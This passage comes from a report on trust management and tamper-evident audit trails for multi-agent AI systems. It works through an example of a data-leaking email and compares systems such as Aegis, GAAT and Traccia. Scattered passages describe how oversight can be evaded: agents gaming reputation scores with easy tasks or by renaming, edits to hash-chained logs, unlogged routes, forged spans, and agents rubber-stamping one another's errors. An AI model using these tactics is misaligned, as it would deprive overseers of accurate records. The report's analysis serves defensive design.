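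FIDES's labels could fill a gap in ordinary traces because they follow data from one step to the next. A label on the email's attachment could list everyone who might have written part of it. But a model's answer takes on the labels of everything the model read, so the label would show possible influences, not the actual source of a sentence. The company would also have to keep the contents of the hidden variables, or an investigator would find only their names.

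For an opaque agent, the company would also need the supplier's logs, and would probably have to secure access by contract before anything went wrong.

Storing the messages between agents adds to the privacy risk of detailed records. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found private data in the system logs in more than 60 per cent of cases for all five models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private data appeared in the logs in 85 per cent of cases and in the data sent to tools in 74 per cent. In the email case, the logs would still contain the personnel rows even if a guardrail had stopped every email.

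## What do surveys of trust management provide?

Guardrails check messages and actions as they occur, but a company has to decide in advance which agents may handle, for example, personnel records. Computer scientists have long called this kind of decision trust management. The term originally meant checking credentials against a policy. A separate line of research computes reputations from past behavior. Recent surveys use "trust" much more broadly, for almost everything that might make an agent safe to rely on.

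### Credentials checked against a policy

Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) pointed out in *Decentralized Trust Management* that certificates in the security systems of their time could show who a cryptographic key belonged to, but not what that person was allowed to do. Every application needed its own code to determine that.

Their prototype, PolicyMaker, attaches permissions directly to keys. An application gives it the local policy, the requester's credentials and a description of the proposed action. PolicyMaker returns yes, no, or a list of further conditions that would make the action acceptable. For example, a company could authorise a key to sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, and up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns.

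In the email case, the company could let the notification agent use its key to email colleagues, but require a manager's countersignature for outside addresses. This rule would work from the agent's first day because it doesn't depend on the agent's past behavior. However, PolicyMaker relies on the application's description of the action. If the harness described the email as "departmental statistics", the check could approve an attachment containing 412 rows of personnel data.

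PolicyMaker also works without identifying who holds a key. Blaze and colleagues give the example of an electronic voting system, which must confirm that someone is a registered voter without revealing who they are. An investigator, however, needs to find out who approved the email. A log entry showing that an authorised key countersigned it wouldn't identify that person unless the company had kept a list of key holders.

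In PolicyMaker, a new credential can only add permissions, so evidence that an agent has behaved badly doesn't reduce its permissions until someone revokes a credential or changes the policy. The delegation tokens described earlier have a similar limit, because they show what an agent may do but not how well it has performed.

### A reputation score, worked through

Reputation systems use that missing evidence. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a score for strangers who trade online. Let r be the total amount of good feedback about an agent and s the total amount of bad feedback. The expected probability that the next interaction will go well is:

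E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no history scores 1/2. If the database agent has answered ten queries, returning the right data eight times and too much data twice, its score is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2 + 2) = 9/12, or 0.75. One more good answer would raise the score to 10/13, about 0.77, and one more bad answer would lower it to 9/13, about 0.69.

Feedback can also be mixed, such as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad for a partly satisfactory answer. Jøsang and Ismail let feedback on valuable transactions carry more weight, which matters when some failures are more serious than others. If the company gave the disclosure of personnel rows a weight of 20, that event would lower the score from 0.75 to about 0.28 (9/32). The formula can't determine whether 20 is the right weight.

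*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's reputation, its public record, from trust, the private threshold a delegator sets for a particular task. The company might accept a score of 0.75 for departmental totals but require 0.99 for personnel records. Under the beta formula, a new agent would need 98 good interactions in a row to reach 0.99.

But those 98 interactions might all have been easy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. People have done much the same. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other, and the buyer became suspicious just before paying.

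Reputation systems also depend on stable identities. A trader with a bad record can start again under a new name, and a company can easily rename a piece of software. Under the beta formula, any agent with a score below 0.5 would benefit from a new name.

### When the model or prompt changes

The beta score assumes that each participant's probability of success stays the same over time (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). But an agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt and tools, and its owner can replace any of these without changing the agent's name.

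Suppose the company gives the database agent a new model that returns personnel rows every time. The agent starts with its old score of 0.75. The score drops to 0.69 after one failure and takes six failures in a row to reach 0.5, the score an unknown agent starts with. The ten earlier interactions keep the score high, even though they provide almost no evidence about the new model.

Jøsang and Ismail offer a partial remedy, a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new piece of feedback, the system multiplies the old totals by λ:

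r(new) = λ × r(old) + latest good feedback
s(new) = λ × s(old) + latest bad feedback

With λ = 0.7 and starting totals of 8 and 2, the score falls to 0.49 after three failures. Forgetting makes the score react faster, but it also limits the remembered evidence to 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 interactions. Even an agent that never fails therefore can't score above about 0.81, so it could never reach the 0.99 threshold for personnel records. Forgetting wouldn't prevent the new model's first disclosure either.

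The company could instead keep a separate history for each combination of model, prompt and tools. This would make the score meaningful again, but an agent that changes every month might never build up much history. Replaying old tasks before each release would give some evidence sooner.

Researchers have started to use beta scores with language-model agents. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) introduces TASMAN, a test in which agents negotiate repeatedly and update their trust after every game. In one version, a language model gives feedback on each counterpart and the beta formula turns that feedback into a score. In the others, the model scores five fixed behaviours or chooses its own criteria. The beta formula makes the calculation consistent but doesn't check whether the feedback is accurate, so an agent that misses a deception could report a good experience.

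### The pillars of the TRiSM survey

The survey *TRiSM for Agentic AI* covers much more than credentials and reputation. Raza and colleagues adapt an industry framework for trust, risk and security management to systems of language-model agents. They organise it into pillars, but say there are four in some places and list five in others.

| Pillar | Practices it includes | Possible use in the email case |
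|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Logs of reasoning; tests that remove one agent's contribution | Rerun the task without the database agent's rows |
| ModelOps (managing models over their lifetime) | Version control for models and prompts; tests before release; rollback | Check whether the database agent's prompt changed before the disclosure |
| Application security | Filtering of prompts; authentication; minimal permissions | Stop the database agent from reading personnel rows |
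| Model privacy | Data minimisation; anonymisation; computation on encrypted data | Send totals instead of rows |
| Governance | Named owners; documentation; compliance with the law | Find out who approved the database agent's access |

ModelOps addresses the weakness of the beta score. If the company records which model and prompt versions handled each task, it can tell which part of an agent's history still applies.

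For their review, Raza and colleagues searched digital libraries for work published between January 2022 and May 2025, and added a few older papers for background. They shortlisted 250 papers from titles and abstracts and kept 180 after reading the full texts. Four reviewers rated the papers on four questions, such as whether the methods were well documented. A paper with more than two "low" ratings could be excluded or kept only for context, so the review is broad, but its evidence isn't necessarily strong.

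The peer-reviewed version by Raza and colleagues appeared in *AI Open* in 2026. Its search ended in May 2025, too early to include MAS-Guard, AUDITA and most of the other systems that now provide measurements. Raza and colleagues describe the work as a conceptual survey. It proposes no new architecture and includes no benchmark tests, and they acknowledge that researchers have mostly demonstrated such controls in laboratories or on narrow tasks.

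### Four classes of risk

Raza and colleagues sort the risks of multi-agent systems into four classes:

- **Adversarial attacks**, in which someone manipulates an agent, perhaps through prompt injection, and the effects spread to others.
- **Data leakage**, in which agents disclose sensitive information through shared memory or messages.
- **Agent collusion and mode collapse**, in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes or settle on a poor solution.
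- **Emergent behaviours**, which arise from the interaction of agents, tools and memory and which ordinary tests may miss.

The list is useful to a company deciding what to test, but less useful for classifying an incident, because the classes overlap. The email disclosure counts as data leakage because of its result, but it would also count as an adversarial attack if a planted instruction had caused it. An investigator would need to record the cause and the result separately.

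Raza and colleagues also use "collusion" more broadly than TAMAS, the attack benchmark in which colluding agents deliberately pursue an attacker's goal. They apply the word to a failure that required no bad motive, in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. The planning module made an error, and the planner, coder and tester then approved one another's work because none of them had an outside source to check it against.

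If the three agents in this case had rated one another in a reputation system after the task, each would have received good feedback for a faulty program. Raza and colleagues mention agent frameworks that introduce trust scores and have agents check each other's outputs, but such scores need evidence from outside the group, such as a test that the program must pass.

### The survey's advice on audit trails

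Raza and colleagues recommend that a system log every decision and interaction with its time, context, agent role and justification. The log should record each handoff, so that a reviewer can follow a task from a planning agent to a coding agent to a testing agent. Role labels would also let the reviewer look for patterns, such as a "Reviewer" agent that keeps approving outputs the "Researcher" agent had marked as doubtful.

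A table makes this advice more concrete by pairing each control with the evidence it should produce. Rules in the orchestrator should produce gate logs, human checks should produce approval and override records, and changes to agents should produce a record of who approved them. An auditor could use the table as a list of documents to request. In the email case, she could use it to find the approval, the guardrail's decision and the owner of the database agent.

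The survey's advice touches on all five of Nian and colleagues' conditions but usually lacks the detail needed to meet them. For instance, a role label shows that a notification agent acted, but not which delegation covered the action. The survey recommends tamper-evident logs and mentions blockchain as one option, but doesn't compare designs.

The advice on keeping full records also conflicts with the advice on privacy. Raza and colleagues recommend that agents forget personal details after completing a task, but they also recommend keeping prompts, tool calls, inputs and outputs in an audit trail that nobody can change.

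Raza and colleagues overstate the value of detailed logs when they write that these ensure a company can determine responsibility after a bad outcome. In the experiments on failure attribution, even a full log often wasn't enough to establish which step was faulty.

### Do the two metrics measure trustworthiness?

The survey introduces two metrics. The Component Synergy Score (CSS) is meant to measure how well agents enable one another's work. Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE) combines measures of whether an agent picks the right tools, gives them correct parameters and uses them efficiently.

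Two simplified formulas make it possible to see how scores of this type behave. They are illustrations built from those descriptions, not Raza and colleagues' own definitions:

CSS (simplified) = useful handoffs / all handoffs

TUE (simplified) = share of calls to the right tool × share with correct parameters × share that were necessary

The email case has three handoffs. The orchestrator passes the request to the database agent, the database agent returns its rows, and the orchestrator passes them to the notification agent. Each recipient gets what it needs to continue, so the simplified CSS is 3/3, or 1.

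The agents make three tool calls, one query and two attempts to send an email. All three use the right tool, and all three pass the parameter check if the evaluator checks only that the parameters are valid. The blocked attempt achieves nothing, so two of the three calls are necessary, and the simplified TUE is 1 × 1 × 2/3, or 0.67.

Without the guardrail, the first email would have gone out and there would have been only two calls, both apparently necessary, which would have raised the TUE to 1. The private records would have reached the recipient with or without the guardrail.

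A stricter evaluator might compare the parameters with the employee's request for departmental totals. The query and both attachments would then be wrong, and the TUE would be 0. Such a metric measures performance rather than trust unless "correct" includes the company's rules about data.

Raza and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one that behaves safely, fairly and predictably. Good teamwork and accurate tool use may contribute to this, but agents could also cooperate smoothly to steal data. The survey's glossary describes a more suitable measure, a trust score that combines accuracy, the rate of safety violations, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Raza and colleagues caution that a combined score can hide a particular weakness, and they advise publishing its components.

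### How other surveys differ

A shorter survey, *Trust, Risk, and Security in Agentic AI*, presents five pillars, similar threats and the same two metrics, so its agreement with Raza and colleagues adds little independent support.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) organises the subject around the system life cycle. It describes the TRiSM survey as centred on security management, whereas its own focus is on the properties and controls that agents need in operation. It also discusses a survey that arranges threats and defences by agent component, such as memory or tools.

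A survey's structure affects where a reader would look for the email disclosure. A survey arranged by pillars would put it under privacy or security, one arranged by an agent's parts would put it under tools or memory, and one arranged by life cycle would put it under the stage when someone should have caught it. A company could reasonably use more than one, since pillars might help it assign the problem to a department and life cycle stages might help it schedule a test.

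*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (August 2026) covers open networks whose agents belong to many owners. Raza and colleagues mostly assume that an organisation can set rules for its agents, name their owners and inspect their logs. In an open network there may be no one with that power, so the blockchain survey concentrates on identity registration, attestation, reputation, deposits and insurance. It finds that most existing work consists of local protocols, proposed architectures and isolated prototypes. Both surveys report a shortage of evidence from real use, but they recommend quite different controls.

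*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (July 2026) finds a related gap in older research. Trust models have existed for decades, but they assume that all the information is available within one platform. A telephone company, for example, has no standard way to get one supplier's system to report how trustworthy it rates another supplier's tool. Even if two suppliers both reported 0.75, the figures might not be comparable, because one could be a beta score and the other an average of test results.

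These surveys are most useful for their vocabulary and their lists of threats. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness lets a company ask separately, after the email disclosure, whether the database agent was reliable and whether the approver relied on it too readily. A list of threats collected from 180 studies can also alert engineers to failures that their own agents haven't yet produced. Raza and colleagues report one in which a customer service agent wrote sarcastic comments into a shared store of feedback. Another agent used the store to adjust the system's replies, which then took on an inappropriate tone. A team that had tested only for malicious input might not have anticipated this failure.

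### How trust should limit an agent

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (October 2026) builds on earlier work that found a "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox", in which agents with more trust in each other complete more tasks but also share too much and drift beyond their authority. If the notification agent accepted whatever the database agent sent, it would finish sooner but would also put the personnel rows in the email.

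The paper treats trust as something that the system keeps verifying and can withdraw, and uses it to limit what an agent may do. It combines several trust scores with a generalised mean. In its simplest, unweighted form, with n scores x₁ to xₙ, this is:

Φₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The value of p determines how much one low score reduces the overall score. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for competence, 0.9 for reliability and 0.2 for its handling of private data. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 0.67. With p = −1, it gives 0.42. As p falls towards minus infinity, the overall score approaches the lowest of the three, 0.2.

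A company that required a score of 0.6 for access to personnel records would admit this agent if it used the average, but refuse it under either of the other settings. A low p is probably safer for access decisions, because competence doesn't compensate for carelessness with private data. But with a low p, a single faulty measurement could lock out a good agent.

### Claims, proofs, stakes and reputation in agent protocols

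When agents from different companies interact, neither can inspect the other's logs. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026) points out that MCP and A2A standardise communication but do not specify how agents establish trust. It studies agents that use ERC-8004, a specification that adds identities, reputation and validation through a blockchain.

Agents can offer four main kinds of evidence about themselves:

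| Evidence | How it works | What it would leave open in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent publishes a description of itself, such as an A2A agent card | Whether the description is true |
| Proof | Cryptography shows that a stated model produced an output, or protected hardware attests to the software it is running | Whether the agent should have had the personnel rows |
| Stake | The owner deposits money and loses it if a rerun of the task exposes misconduct | Whether anyone reruns the task, and whether the deposit is large enough |
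| Reputation | Earlier clients rate the agent | Whether the ratings are honest and concern the same model and a similar task |

ERC-8004 matches the evidence to the value at risk. Client ratings may be enough for a cheap task, while an expensive one may call for a stake or a proof. A complicated proof could easily cost more than some agent transactions are worth. *Trust Without Trusting* (May 2026) cites a marketplace in which 69,000 bots had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each.

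Stakes work only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If an owner could sell the personnel rows for $500 and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $5,000 to deter a purely self-interested owner. The deposit would do less to prevent honest mistakes, though it would give owners a reason to test their agents.

Proofs are the strongest evidence, but they support narrower claims. For example, a proof that the notification agent ran the advertised model wouldn't show whether the email contained private rows. Reputation reflects an agent's conduct more directly, but it is easier to manipulate and may be based on an earlier version of the agent.

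*Trust Without Trusting* proposes that a service sign its verdicts about agents in a form that anyone can recompute. A company could then check that a verdict followed from the stated rule and inputs without relying on the service. This check would catch an arithmetic error or a misapplied rule, but not a false input. Each company would still decide for itself whether to deal with the agent.

### Which recommendations are ready to use?

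The surveys often list established controls next to ideas that nobody has tested on agents. Sorting both by their supporting evidence gives a rather different picture from a list of pillars.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Working implementations | Certificates that tie keys to identities; permissions based on an agent's role; version control for prompts; human approval of risky actions; client ratings in online markets; the agent network that uses ERC-8004 |
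| Prototypes | PolicyMaker's credential checks; beta scores among negotiating language models; many blockchain designs for attestation and stakes |
| Named or proposed without tests in the surveys | CSS and TUE; rules that update themselves when an agent enters a new country; public test environments for multi-agent governance |

An approval step can work as implemented and still be ineffective. In the email case, the manager was shown only the covering email, so they couldn't judge the attachment and let it through. Raza and colleagues also describe human approval in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that pauses so that chemists can check a proposed reaction. A chemist can judge the reaction if they understand it.

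Most of the controls in the top row come from ordinary computer security and software engineering, and a company can adopt them without settling how to measure trust between agents. Reputation across companies is a harder problem because it requires honest feedback, stable identities and a shared way to report changes to an agent's model or prompt. Without that shared reporting, a buyer could see thousands of good ratings for a supplier's agent and be unable to tell that they were for an earlier model.

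## What have attempts at a single audit trail achieved?

In the email case, the evidence is spread across a trace, a guardrail's log, a chat message and a settings file. Several projects have tried to combine such evidence in one record and make later edits detectable. Their developers' tests suggest that software can check, record and sign each tool call without slowing agents down much. But the tests measure blocked actions and delays, not whether an investigator could reach a verdict from the record.

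### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, which most of these projects use, produces 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, start their chain with the fixed word "GENESIS":

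h₀ = "GENESIS"
hᵢ = SHA-256(entry i, followed by hᵢ₋₁)

Three entries from the email case could form the chain below. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The guardrail blocks draft 1 | GENESIS | 4f1a |
| 2 | The manager approves draft 2 after seeing only the covering text | 4f1a | 9c07 |
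| 3 | The email tool sends draft 2 | 9c07 | e35b |

After the complaint, an engineer changes entry 2 to state that the manager had also seen the attachment, which would shift the blame to her. A checking program then recalculates the fingerprints in order. Entry 1 still gives 4f1a. Entry 2 now gives b2d8, but the log has 9c07, so the check fails there.

The engineer could replace 9c07 with b2d8 in entry 2. That entry would then pass, but entry 3 would still list 9c07 as the previous fingerprint, so the check would fail there. If the engineer also changes that link to b2d8 and recalculates entry 3's fingerprint, it changes from e35b to, say, 71c4, and the whole chain passes. Only someone who had kept a copy of e35b elsewhere would notice the change.

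A chain on its own doesn't protect its most recent entries either. If the engineer deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it, but that is true only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain should end.

### What signatures and outside witnesses add

A digital signature makes it harder to rebuild the chain. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An engineer without the private key could recalculate the fingerprints but couldn't sign the altered entry.

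But the company usually controls the key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again. Shah and Kathrotia's design excludes this case by assuming that the operator can't rewrite the store.

An auditor can detect such a rewrite if the company regularly sends its latest fingerprint to an outside witness it doesn't control, which stores the fingerprint with the time. If the witness received e35b on the day of the email and the company later produces a log in which entry 3 has the fingerprint 71c4, the auditor knows that someone changed the log. The witness never receives the email or the personnel rows. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an external timestamping or transparency service as the witness. A company that sends a fingerprint every hour has up to an hour to change new entries undetected.

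Some systems use a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the company needs to show only that entry and about 20 fingerprints. An investigator could check the approval of one email without reading the rest of the log.

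### What no chain can prove

All of these methods protect an entry only after the software has written it. Even the witness's copy can't reveal an action that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start.

Shah and Kathrotia describe attacks that steer an agent onto an unlogged route or overflow the log's buffer. An attacker can also plant text falsely labelled as coming from a trusted source. In a study they cite, one such line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it stopped this attack, because the harness no longer had to rely on the text itself to establish where it came from.

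Software can sometimes infer that an entry is missing. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) trained a statistical model on 8,000 ordinary runs to learn which events usually follow one another. An agent that confirms an order without first recording a routing step would produce an unlikely sequence and trigger an alert. The method detected 92.3 per cent of omissions, compared with 71 per cent for a simpler method that counted events. It failed mostly on retries and fallbacks absent from its training data. The email case also involved a retry, so an omission there might be hard to detect. An alert would suggest only that something was missing, and the investigator would still have to find out what.

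### Checking and signing calls before they run

Aegis, a system by Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, combines a guardrail with a signed log. A developer adds two lines of code, and Aegis then intercepts the model's tool calls and makes the agent wait while a gateway checks each one:

1. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If it has to stop before reaching the end, it marks the call as suspicious.
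2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, access to sensitive files and leaks of personal data.
3. It checks the call against the company's own rules.
4. It allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks calls that violate a rule and sends high-risk calls to a person. The agent pauses for up to five minutes while the reviewer looks at the full arguments.
5. It signs the record with a key that belongs to that agent and adds it to a SHA-256 chain.

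Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis themselves. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set they selected from known techniques. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent), all of them database queries that used "or" to combine conditions. In 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

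The perfect score is weak evidence about new attacks, because the patterns cover most of the categories the test attacks came from. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent.

In the email case, Aegis would have shown the approver more than the covering text. But it might never have sent her the email for approval, because the personal data the paper lists includes email addresses, social security numbers and card numbers, but not names or salaries. The company would probably have needed its own rule for attachments.

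Nian and colleagues, two of whom also built Aegis, find that it directly supports every condition except responsibility attribution. Its records identify the session and the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of delegation. The researchers acknowledge that all the evidence in their paper comes from their own tools. Aegis's record is complete only for the calls it intercepts, so it misses any that bypass its software.

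In April, Microsoft (2026) launched the Agent Governance Toolkit, a similar but broader product. It connects to the extension points of existing agent frameworks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. It checks tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents against a policy, and records the decisions in a hash chain.

Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, a record of one design decision, explains why the developers chose a chain. Someone can change an ordinary append-only file without being detected, and a blockchain would have been too slow and too complicated to operate. The developers wanted auditors to be able to verify the log offline and the chain to add less than a millisecond to each decision.

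The toolkit can also produce a "Decision BOM" (bill of materials), which Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines as a reconstruction of all the inputs, context and outputs of a governance decision. For the second email, it could show which policy the toolkit applied and what information was available at the time. According to Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the toolkit blocks an action if an error prevents it from evaluating the policy. This avoids the misleading "allow" that a crashed guardrail could leave in a trace.

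Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit doesn't detect planted instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning, or harmful sequences of individually permitted actions. The email disclosure could be such a sequence if the policy allowed the database agent to run queries and the notification agent to send emails.

Microsoft (2026) explained in May that the toolkit's audit chain also runs in the same process as the agent. An attacker who took over that process might be able to stop the logging or write false entries. A separate guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, says the project recommends running agents in separate containers, which isolate one program from another. The guide lists 992 conformance tests, 157 of them for audit and compliance. These tests check whether the software follows its specifications, but not whether it stops harmful actions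 or whether its records would satisfy an investigator.

### Acting on live telemetry

Pathak and Jain built Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry (GAAT), a system that uses the traces a company already collects from its agents to enforce the company's rules. GAAT extends OpenTelemetry spans with fields for the kind of data involved, its sensitivity, the legal jurisdiction and the chain of agents that handled the data. The software signs each span, and a central service checks the signature and compares the span with 25 policies.

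GAAT has five possible responses: allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine. Quarantine cuts off an agent's access to messages, tools and the network. Numbering the responses from 0 to 4, GAAT chooses one as follows:

level = min(4, b + ⌊n / k⌋)

Here b is the starting level for that type of violation, n is the agent's number of recent violations, and k is the number of violations that raises the response by one level. The brackets mean rounding down. If a violation starts at level 1 and k is 2, an agent with four recent violations gets a level 3 response, and GAAT redirects its action. A burst of violations sends the agent straight to quarantine, which only a person can lift.

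When Pathak and Jain replaced these intermediate levels with a simple choice between allowing and denying, the false positive rate rose from 1.1 to 8.9 per cent, because the system had to deny borderline cases outright.

For the main test, Pathak and Jain ran five agents that handled European customers' orders. They inserted violations into 5 per cent of 5,000 operations and gave the same workload to four other set-ups.

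| System | Violations prevented (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing with a dashboard | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| Cedar, a language for authorisation rules | 76.8 | 2.5 |
| Checks at each agent, in the style of NeMo Guardrails | 78.8 | 4.2 |
| Central gateway | 89.4 | 1.8 |
| GAAT | 98.3 | 0.9 |

Pathak and Jain attribute much of the difference to violations that involve several agents. For example, an order agent passes a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each handover looks acceptable by itself, and only the full chain shows that the data has left Europe. The other systems didn't receive this chain and mostly ran with default settings. The comparison is therefore better evidence for tracking data across agents than for GAAT as the best way to do it.

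The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The 5,000 operations contained only 250 violations, and 98.3 per cent of 250 isn't a whole number. In a second test, with 12,000 traces from 48 hours of operation, GAAT reportedly prevented 99.7 per cent of violations, and about 37 escaped. But 37 is 0.3 per cent of all the traces, so the 99.7 per cent seems to count traces without violations. If one trace in 20 had contained a violation, as in the first test, the true prevention rate would have been about 94 per cent.

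GAAT cannot stop the action recorded in a span, because its median delay of 127 milliseconds starts when the span ends and the action is already over. In the example trace of the email case, the query ended 12 seconds before the first attempt to send an email, so GAAT could have intervened in time if the query's span had labelled the rows as personnel data. If the first sign of trouble had been in the span of the successful email, GAAT would have been too late. Aegis avoids this problem by holding each call until it has decided whether to allow it.

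Signing the spans helped keep false telemetry from misleading the system. GAAT detected 98.7 per cent of forged spans. When it refused every high-risk operation it could not verify, 1.3 per cent of forgeries got through, but the attack reduced the system's availability by 8.2 per cent. When it let unverified operations continue, availability didn't fall, but 18.4 per cent of forgeries got through.

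*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that also builds on OpenTelemetry but concentrates on producing evidence for regulators. The tool collects spans, looks for signs that guardrails ran, and lets staff record reviews and incidents next to the traces. It can then export everything as an "evidence package", with labels that link each record to articles of the EU AI Act.

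When a run ends, Traccia checks whether the agent called models or used tools, and reports any expected guardrail that left no sign of having run. This addresses a weakness of ordinary logs, because an investigator could then distinguish an email that a guardrail had checked and allowed from one that no guardrail had checked.

The evidence packages are less secure than the paper suggests. It calls the documentation tamperproof, but the protection it describes is a SHA-256 fingerprint of the exported file. Someone who can edit both the file and the fingerprint could hide a change by calculating a new fingerprint, unless an outsider has kept the original one. By default, Traccia limits nested spans to ten levels, which might cut off a long chain of delegation. It deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan but keeps governance records separately, so the record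 of a manager's approval could outlast the trace that shows what she approved.

The paper gives a worked example of a loan assistant, in which one guardrail blocks manipulated requests and another removes personal data, but it includes no quantitative tests. Apart from such guardrails, the system mostly observes and sends alerts. Its developers at Algen.AI plan to add more enforcement.

### Decisions made before the run

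A log of tool calls can't show who gave the database agent access to the personnel records, because someone made that decision before the run began. Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail covers this earlier history. Their software records which data developers used to train a model, how they evaluated it, when they put it into service and which settings they later changed. Managers use a separate tool to record approvals, exceptions and formal statements, with their reasons and any conditions.

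In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could find out which version of the model was running, which instructions it had and who had approved it. They would still have to examine other logs and interview staff to find out why the customer received that advice.

The software is a small Python library that shows the design can work, but Ojewale and colleagues report no measurements of its speed or accuracy. Nian and colleagues credit it with strong evidence integrity but point out that its event types don't include tool calls, retries or delegation between agents. In the email case, it could show who gave the agent access to the personnel data, while a record like that of Aegis could show what the agent then did.

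Neither would show whether an instruction was lost when the harness condensed a long conversation. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the condensed versions kept on average 17 per cent of users' constraints. The employee's request for departmental totals could lose the word "departmental" this way, and the tool calls would show only the result.

Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose recording a hash-chained entry each time information moves between the model's prompt, the run's history, long-term memory and the outside world. Each entry would identify what went in and what came out, with any approvals and user constraints that still applied. They tested this in 240 runs with deliberate faults. The records revealed violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed, and the checks that didn't need a model took microseconds.

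### How the systems meet the five conditions

The Aegis ratings in the table below come from Nian and colleagues. The other ratings are based on the systems' published descriptions, so they show what each system is designed to do, not how well it works in practice.

| System | Actions | Phases of the run | Policy checks | Responsibility | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Yes, for intercepted calls | Yes, including blocks and approvals | Yes | Partly: agent and session | Signed hash chain |
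| Microsoft's toolkit | Yes, for governed actions | Partly | Yes | Partly: agent's identity | Hash chain |
| GAAT | Partly: operations and data labels | Partly: timeouts and retries can break the chain | Yes | Partly: chain of agents | Signed spans and a Merkle tree |
| Traccia | Partly: contents may be redacted | Partly: nested spans have a limit | Partly | Partly: reviewer's identity | Fingerprints of contents and exports |
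| Ojewale and colleagues' library | No record of tool calls | No; it covers the model's life instead | Partly | Partly: owners and approvers | Hash chain, with signatures as an option |

These projects are weakest at attributing responsibility. A company could improve this by adding verified delegation identifiers to the records of Aegis or GAAT, but none of the projects has tested that combination.

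### Do full records cost too much?

Recording every action adds little delay in the published tests, though some companies may object to the storage it needs. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds to add an entry to a hash chain, about a ten-thousandth of the median delay that Aegis causes. Most of Aegis's delay therefore probably comes from inspecting calls and sending them to the gateway, which a company with guardrails has to do anyway.

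The storage an audit trail needs depends mainly on whether it includes message contents. According to Pathak and Jain, 50 agents can produce more than 10,000 interactions an hour. Mishra and Sharad's records, which leave out message contents, averaged about 590 bytes. At one record per interaction, 10,000 interactions an hour would take up roughly 6 megabytes an hour, or about 50 gigabytes a year. Including contents would take much more space: if each of the 412 personnel rows took up 200 bytes, the attachment to a single email would need as much space as about 140 of these records.

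Running the whole system costs more than storing the log. Pathak and Jain estimate about $180 a month for GAAT with five agents and $720 with 50. They measured the 50-agent set-up with artificial telemetry instead of live models, and warn that their estimates may be too low.

Staff time could be the largest expense. If agents made 10,000 tool calls an hour and Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of them, it would raise 120 false alarms an hour. Reviewers who received that many requests might start approving them without reading them, which would weaken the guardrail and make recorded approvals less meaningful. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, which would help because all six of their false alarms had the same cause.

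Nian and colleagues answer the objection about cost and privacy by arguing that companies should design their evidence better instead of giving it up. For example, companies could record only the fields that their policies require, though this would make it harder to check compliance with policies added later.

### Redaction, commitments and the duty to erase

Redaction could keep a second copy of the personnel rows out of the log. Traccia, for instance, can replace an email address with "[REDACTED_EMAIL]" before it exports a trace. But pattern-matching software may miss names and salaries. If it removes them, the investigator may be unable to confirm that the email disclosed them.

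With a cryptographic commitment, the company puts the text in a restricted store and enters only its fingerprint in the log. If a dispute arises, an auditor can obtain the text, recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has changed the text.

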